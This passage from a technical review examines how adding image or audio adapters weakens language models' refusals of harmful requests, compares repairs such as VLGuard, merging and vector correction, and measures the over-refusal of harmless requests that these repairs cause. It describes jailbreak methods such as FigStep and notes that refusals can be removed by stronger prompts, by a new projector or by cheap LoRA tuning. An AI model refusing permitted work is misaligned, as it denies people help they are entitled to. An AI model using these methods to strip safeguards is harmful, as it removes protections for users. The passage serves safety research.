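The audio components still matter, since replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered $G$ by 4.7. The projector might also carry refusal information in a form that the test could not detect. The size of the layer-16 effect is uncertain because the harmless requests followed fixed templates while the harmful ones were natural commands, so part of the signal may reflect phrasing. With naturally written harmless questions, the effect shrank to 1.79 but was still far larger than in an early layer. Foo and Lee do not claim to have found where in the model refusal is determined.

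Their baseline results show how much refusal of spoken requests varies between systems:

| System | Inherited language model | Harmful spoken requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, frozen | 87% |
| Ultravox | Llama-3.1-8B | 83% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 68% |
| Voxtral-Mini | Ministral | 60% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B | Almost none |

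The rates seem to come from about 60 requests per system, so the small gap between DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox could easily be chance. The gap between those two and LLaMA-Omni is too large to be chance. All three started from the same language model, so a system built on a model that refuses harmful text will not necessarily refuse harmful speech. The adapter, its training data or later changes to the weights can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse.

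DeSTA2.5, the only system in the table that Foo and Lee describe as having a frozen language model, refused 87% of harmful spoken requests. Its language model also receives a written transcript of the speech, so many of these refusals may be ordinary refusals of text. The result shows that a frozen model can refuse most harmful spoken requests when it has a transcript, but not that audio tokens alone would be enough.

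Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, compared two systems on 1,400 harmful requests in 14 categories, all spoken in one synthetic voice. They counted only the requests a system had understood.

| System | Refused | Answered harmlessly | Harmful or risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 50.0% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
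| Qwen2-Audio | 46.2% | 41.9% | 11.4% |

Most of the answers that weren't refusals contained nothing harmful, so the low refusal rates are less bad than they look. Refusal rates also varied by subject. Phi-4-multimodal refused 84.9% of requests to violate someone's privacy but only 10.1% of requests on controversial topics, and most of its other answers on those topics were harmless.

Aloufi and colleagues also estimated that giving requests as speech instead of text reduces safety by about 22% for Phi-4-multimodal and 31% for Qwen2-Audio, in relative terms. Phi-4-multimodal uses its original weights for text but adds its audio LoRA for speech, so its loss could come from the new input, the extra weights or both. Keeping the original weights for text therefore does not ensure that the model responds as safely to speech.

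### No refusal tests for the GLM adapters

Baseten's adapters would allow a much cleaner test, because the language model is unchanged and has no new weights inside its layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* reports benchmarks of visual knowledge and perception, but no refusal test for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. Baseten's page for the released GLM-5.2 system doesn't mention a safety evaluation either.

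There are reasons to expect GLM's refusals to change. If nearly all of Kimi-K3's answers in the projector's training data complied, the projector may have learned to produce image tokens that make GLM more willing to answer, much as tuning a language model's own weights on compliant examples can. The projector had already suppressed GLM's usual reasoning before it answers, so image tokens can override at least one trained behaviour. However, GLM's refusals may be robust enough to persist, and the blank-image results show that some models become stricter with an image.

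Adding refusals to the projector's training data might not fix the problem, because a stronger prompt can override behaviour conveyed through the adapter. The Baseten team calls any such guarantee weak.

A direct test would need no training. Someone could send the 1,974 requests from the blank-image study to GLM-5.2 as text alone, then with a blank image, then with a photograph, using the same settings and judge each time. Any consistent difference in refusals would come from the image tokens or from changes the server makes to the prompt when it includes an image.

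## Restoring refusals and the price in over-refusal

A little extra training can make an adapted model refuse harmful requests again. Zong and colleagues tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on safety examples in less than an hour on two A100 processors. But the same training often makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Prompts, filters and corrections to internal vectors act while the model is running and need no training, so the language model can stay frozen.

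### VLGuard, mixed in or applied afterwards

VLGuard, a safety dataset from Zong and colleagues, has 2,000 training images, of which 977 are harmful, such as hateful memes. Each harmless image comes with one harmless and one harmful question, and each harmful image with a single question. GPT-4 wrote the roughly 3,000 question-answer pairs. A builder can mix these pairs into the visual instruction tuning data, where they make up 0.3% for LLaVA-1.5, or train the finished model on them.

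Lee and colleagues tried both with LLaMA-2. The last three columns give accuracy on tests of image understanding. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless refused | MMBench | SEED-Bench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 61.2 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 61.2 |
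| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 2.0 |

Mixing stopped most attacks with images but did little against disguised text requests, which still succeeded 48.6% of the time. On SIUO, where a harmless picture and a harmless question combine into a harmful request, attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time, above the average for image attacks.

Training on VLGuard afterwards stopped nearly all attacks, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless requests. The original LLaMA-2 had refused 68.0% by the same measure, so most of the over-refusal predated the adaptation. Vicuna, by contrast, went from refusing 27.3% of harmless requests originally to 92.8% after the same treatment.

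The average image score fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, but MME accounts for almost nine tenths of the drop. The other two scores fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME consists of yes/no questions, so a model could get about half of them right by guessing, without seeing the images. The 2.0% score on MME therefore suggests that the model refused to answer or replied in a form that the scoring program did not accept.

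Zong and colleagues avoided most of the over-refusal by adding 5,000 ordinary examples to VLGuard. Lee and colleagues do not mention adding any, which could explain much of their 73.2%. The next table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Further training | Harmful text questions answered | Harmless text questions refused | Harmful questions about harmless images answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 8.8% | 87.5% |
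| VLGuard alone | 0.0% | 58.4% | 0.5% |
| With 5,000 LLaVA examples | 6.0% | 19.2% | 0.9% |
| With 5,000 text-only examples | 8.5% | 18.9% | 1.2% |

The separation $d'$ and the refusal threshold $c$ help distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to refuse. The table below gives both values, calculated from Zong and colleagues' refusal rates on XSTest, for each original language model, its adapted version and a version with VLGuard mixed in.

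| Adapted model | $d'$ original | $d'$ adapted | $d'$ with VLGuard | $c$ original | $c$ adapted | $c$ with VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.95 | 1.98 | 2.68 | −0.33 | 0.36 | −0.41 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.28 | 2.33 | 3.57 | −0.46 | −0.12 | −0.79 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 2.36 | 2.19 | 2.75 | −0.70 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

VLGuard moved the threshold back towards refusal in every model, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B it ended close to Vicuna's original value. Separation also improved, but part of that gain may come from the scoring, which looks for the kind of standard refusal phrases that VLGuard teaches models to use. The 3.57 is also imprecise because the model refused all but one of the 200 harmful questions.

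Text-only safety examples did not protect against attacks that used images. When Zong and colleagues used a text-only safety dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused all the plain harmful instructions in AdvBench but still answered 85.1% of harmful questions about harmless images. FigStep, an attack that prints the harmful request inside a picture, still worked 87.0% of the time.

### Over-refusal of requests with images

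XSTest contains only text, so it doesn't measure over-refusal on prompts with images. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two newer models on VLGuard and gave them harmless instructions in three forms. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Text only | With a white image | With a relevant image |
|---|---|---|---|
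| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.6% | 42.2% | 32.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.0% | 48.7% | 42.5% |

Most of VLGuard's answers to harmful requests are short apologies, and all of those requests include an image. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models learned to treat images as a reason to refuse. The Mixed LLaVA-1.5 in the blank-image study, which was also trained on safety examples with images, became stricter in the same way.

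To reduce this over-refusal, the group had a larger model rewrite VLGuard's refusals to begin with reasoning about why the request is unsafe. They also built a new dataset, MIS, with 4,000 training examples that each contain two images. In the MIS tests, the text is neutral and the harm comes from combining the pictures; a camera and a bedroom, for example, can imply secret filming. Training InternVL2.5-8B on MIS and 500 ordinary examples cut the attack success rate from 80.1% to 0.2% on the easier test set and from 84.5% to 0.2% on the harder one. The model's average score on five general image tests rose slightly, from 60.5% to 61.3%.

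Ding and colleagues conclude that this training does not reduce general ability. However, it worsens results on MSSBench, which pairs the same request with one picture that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. The model should help in the first case and warn the user in the second.

| InternVL2.5-8B | Safe cases handled correctly | Unsafe cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 99.7% | 3.0% |
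| VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| VLGuard with reasoning | 88.3% | 35.4% |
| MIS | 87.7% | 40.0% |

If a warning counts as a refusal, $d'$ is 0.84 before safety training, 0.60 with VLGuard, 0.82 with the rewritten answers and 0.91 with MIS. The first value is rough, because before that training the model appears to have warned wrongly only once. Still, on this test MIS seems to have made the model more cautious without making it much better at recognising which pictures make a request unsafe.

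### Training on refusals of harmless requests

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of VLGuard make safety training effective. They replaced its harmful images with ordinary ones, replaced its detailed refusals with one standard sentence, or removed its harmless questions. Training on any of these versions reduced the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 96.4% to below 0.2%. The exception among the four models tested was a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3, on which FigStep attacks succeeded 38.4% of the time after training without the harmful images.

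The group then trained models to refuse 2,000 harmless medical questions. This is the experiment that suggested LLaVA-1.5 could still recognise harm. Training three other models on the same data lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from at least 93% to between 1.8% and 3.6%. A builder can therefore restore many refusals without collecting any harmful material.

However, LLaVA-1.5-7B then answered only 88.4% of the harmless requests in MMInstruct, a set of image questions, down from 100%. With VLGuard, it answered 99.0%. Many of the medical questions asked for a description of an image, so the model had probably learned to refuse such requests.

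The method also needs a high share of refusals. It worked when refusals made up 2,000 of the 7,000 examples in a short extra training run. When Wang and colleagues mixed refusals into the whole second stage at 2% or 5%, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell only to about 60%, and FigStep still worked over 99% of the time. In Zong and colleagues' experiments, mixing in VLGuard at 0.3% cut FigStep's success to zero. Harmful examples are therefore not strictly necessary, but far fewer examples are needed in a large training mix if they are harmful ones.

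### Preference training and frozen layers

Preference training uses two answers to each request, a better one $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$. Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(a^+)}{p_0(a^+)} - \log\frac{p(a^-)}{p_0(a^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability under the model being trained, $p_0$ is the probability under the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Dividing by $p_0$ keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

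They applied it to an adapted Tulu-2, which has LLaMA-2's architecture but had no preference training on safety. SafeRLHF is a text-only preference dataset. SPA-VL has about 90,000 preference examples with images.

| Tulu-2 with vision | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless refused | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.0% |
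| SPA-VL | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 50.2% |

Text-only data again barely helped against attacks with images. SPA-VL worked against both kinds of attack but nearly tripled refusals of harmless requests. Preference training took about 18 hours on four H100s, compared with one hour for VLGuard.

Freezing layers 6 to 14 during visual tuning needs no safety data, but with LLaMA-2 it prevented only part of the damage to safety on text prompts, and most image attacks still worked. It is therefore better used alongside safety data than in place of it.

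### Merging a cautious model with a capable one

Lee and colleagues' preferred repair averages two sets of weights. One belongs to the model trained on VLGuard afterwards, the other to a copy of the same adapted model with extra training on 46,000 conversations about images. Each weight of the merged model is

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

The best balance came at $\alpha = 0.4$, which mixes the safe model and the other model in a 4:6 ratio. For example, a weight that is 0.50 in the safe model and 0.20 in the other becomes 0.32. Averaging takes almost no computation, but the builder must first train both models.

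With LLaMA-2, the attack success rate was 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, about as low as in the safe model alone. Average accuracy on image tasks was 61.6%, close to the 64.3% before safety training. Two more elaborate merging methods gave similar results.

Merging also reduced over-refusal in Vicuna. The merged version refused 31.1% of harmless requests, compared with 92.8% for the safe model and 25.3% before safety training. But its accuracy on image tasks was 49.4%, well below the 61.1% before safety training, so the good balance with LLaMA-2 may not carry over to other models. Lee and colleagues also chose the ratio using the same tests they report, so their results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new requests.

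### Moving harmful requests inside the refusal boundary

In the *MMALIGNER* experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned models with LoRA so that harmful image requests landed just inside the refusal boundary. If $s(x)$ is a request's position along the refusal direction and $\tau$ the position of the boundary, then $\delta = s(x) - \tau$ is negative for a request that falls short. For harmful requests, the training minimises

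$$L = 0.5\,\mathrm{softplus}(-\delta) + 0.05\,\max(0,\delta)^2$$

Softplus is a smooth function that is near zero for large negative inputs and grows steadily for positive ones. The first term therefore pushes harmful requests over the boundary, and the second keeps them from going much further, because moving them too far can damage the model's writing. Another loss keeps the vectors for harmless requests close to their original values.

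Training on only 200 pairs of requests raised the average refusal rate on harmful image requests from 38% to 99.8% across four models. Scores on MMBench fell by about 1%. The models refused at most 3.3% of harmless image requests, but that figure appears to come from about 60 requests, too few to show how the models respond to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The group also tested whether the repairs survive further training. They tuned the repaired models on 1,000 random LLaVA examples for five passes, after which the average refusal rate was 83.0%. Ordinary safety tuning on the same 200 examples held up less well, and the rate fell from 67.3% to 44.3%. A builder who restores refusals and then adds a new skill should therefore test refusals again.

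### Prompts, filters and corrected vectors

Safety prompts, external filters and corrections to internal vectors leave all the weights unchanged. *MMALIGNER* compares several of these on harmful image requests. The table shows refusal rates in percent.

| Repair | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 | 61.3 |
| Written safety reminder | 22.5 | 51.0 | 78.0 | 94.5 |
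| AdaShield, chosen prompts | 92.6 | 39.4 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| MLLM-Protector, filter | 56.4 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| CMRM, corrected vectors | 37.6 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 63.5 |

The reminder is an instruction to answer responsibly. It helped the two newer models most, but not reliably. On VLGuard's test images, it lowered Llama 3.2 Vision's refusal rate from 67.9% to 34.2%.

MLLM-Protector uses one model to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them. Many of its safe answers are therefore not refusals, so refusal rates understate its effect. A separate judge rated at least 96% of its final answers harmless on all four models, compared with 61% to 90% without it. The operator has to run the extra models, and a false alarm can make a harmless answer worse.

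A second kind of filter, ECSO, relies on the language model's refusals on text. If the model's answer looks harmful, ECSO replaces the image with a written caption and queries the model again. But in this comparison, the share of harmless answers fell for three of the four models, including a drop from 90.0% to 46.4% for Llama 3.2 Vision. A caption should not make a model that much less safe, so the group's implementation may be partly responsible.

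CMRM is the correction method that Liu and colleagues built on their representation-shift account. Let $h_o$ be an internal vector for the request with its image, $h_t$ the vector for the text alone and $h_c$ the vector for the text with a meaningless image. The corrected vector is

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

The difference $h_t - h_c$ estimates the shift caused by including an image, so adding it should remove that shift while keeping what that specific image contributed. Liu and colleagues either compute the difference for each request, which takes extra runs of the model, or use one direction for a whole dataset.

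In their tests on VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 3.2% with the first method and to 5.4% with the second. Its score on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell by about two points. In the *MMALIGNER* comparison, CMRM and three related methods lowered MMBench scores by 21% to 32%. That comparison used its own version of CMRM, which changed one layer at every position, whereas the original corrects the last position in all layers.

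The blank-image results also suggest that removing the effect of the image could weaken refusals in models that become stricter when given an image. Anyone using this method should first measure whether an image makes their model more or less strict.

### Data screening and over-refusal in audio models

For audio, Roh and colleagues recommend screening the training data. They compute an embedding $e_i$ for each harmless recording and $g_j$ for each of a set of harmful ones, then find the distance to the nearest harmful recording:

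$$d_i = \min_j\big(1 - \cos(e_i, g_j)\big)$$

Training only on the recordings with the largest $d_i$ kept attack success near zero. The embedding has to suit the model, because harmless questions close to harmful ones in meaning did the most damage to Kimi-Audio, while closeness in sound mattered more for Qwen2.5-Omni. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on the recordings closest in sound lowered attack success on AdvBench from 7.7% to about 3%, so screening by sound alone could discard useful data.

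Their other defence, the written instruction to refuse harmful requests, needs no training. A builder who uses it should check how often the model refuses harmless spoken requests, because text tests can't fully measure this.

Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) built *AOR-Bench*, a test of over-refusal with 3,000 recordings. Each contains speech that sounds harmful on its own and background sound that reveals a harmless situation, such as an emergency response or a game. Human raters checked a tenth of the recordings and judged 95.3% of these harmless in context. The same speech without the background serves as the harmful version.

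Twelve audio models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. Yang and colleagues also publish a combined score $M$. If $T$ is the share of harmful recordings refused and $A$ the share of harmless ones answered, then

$$M = \frac{2TA}{T+A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{MA}{2A-M}$$

The middle column below comes from this second formula.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
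|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 83% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 48.8% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26% | 20.2% |

Qwen2-Audio and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite refused about the same share of harmful recordings, but Gemini refused nearly four times as many harmless ones. Refusing harmful speech therefore does not require high over-refusal. Transcribing the speech first would not solve over-refusal, because the harmless and harmful versions have the same transcript when the background sound is left out.

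### Who can apply each repair

The developer of a released model can strengthen its refusals before release, but cannot train the model on image tokens from an adapter that someone else has yet to build. Zhipu, for instance, had no control over the data Baseten used to train its projector for GLM-5.2. Whoever adds the adapter or runs the resulting system is therefore responsible for most repairs.

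| Repair | Who applies it | Possible with a frozen language model? |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, MIS or SPA-VL | Adapter's builder | Only by training the adapter |
| Freezing safety layers | Adapter's builder | Nothing to add, as all layers are frozen |
| Merging | Anyone with both sets of weights | No |
| Screening training data | Adapter's builder | Yes, for the adapter's data |
| Corrected vectors | Whoever runs the model | Yes |
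| Safety prompt or filter | Whoever runs the model | Yes |

Someone who downloads the adapted model can remove a prompt, a filter or a vector correction. Refusals trained into the language model's weights are only slightly harder to remove. Roh and colleagues cite earlier work that used LoRA to undo a model's safety training for less than $200.

If the language model must stay frozen, the builder can still train refusals into the adapter. *MMALIGNER* tests this by training only the connector between the encoder and the language model. The training used 200 pairs of requests and two losses. One loss rewarded a standard refusal of harmful image requests, and the other kept the model's word probabilities on harmless ones close to their original values.

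The average refusal rate on harmful image requests rose from 38% to 70.8%, while MMBench scores fell by about 10%. LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate rose from 25.4% to 60.0%, but its share of harmless answers stayed at 61%, so its gain was doubtful. For the other three models, the share of harmless answers rose to at least 96.9%. Training only the connector can therefore restore many refusals without changing the model's text behaviour.

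Refusals learned this way are still a weak safeguard. The Baseten team warns that a stronger prompt can override them, and an attacker usually controls the text that accompanies the image. The refusals also depend on that one adapter, so anyone with the released language model can avoid them by training a new projector without safety examples.
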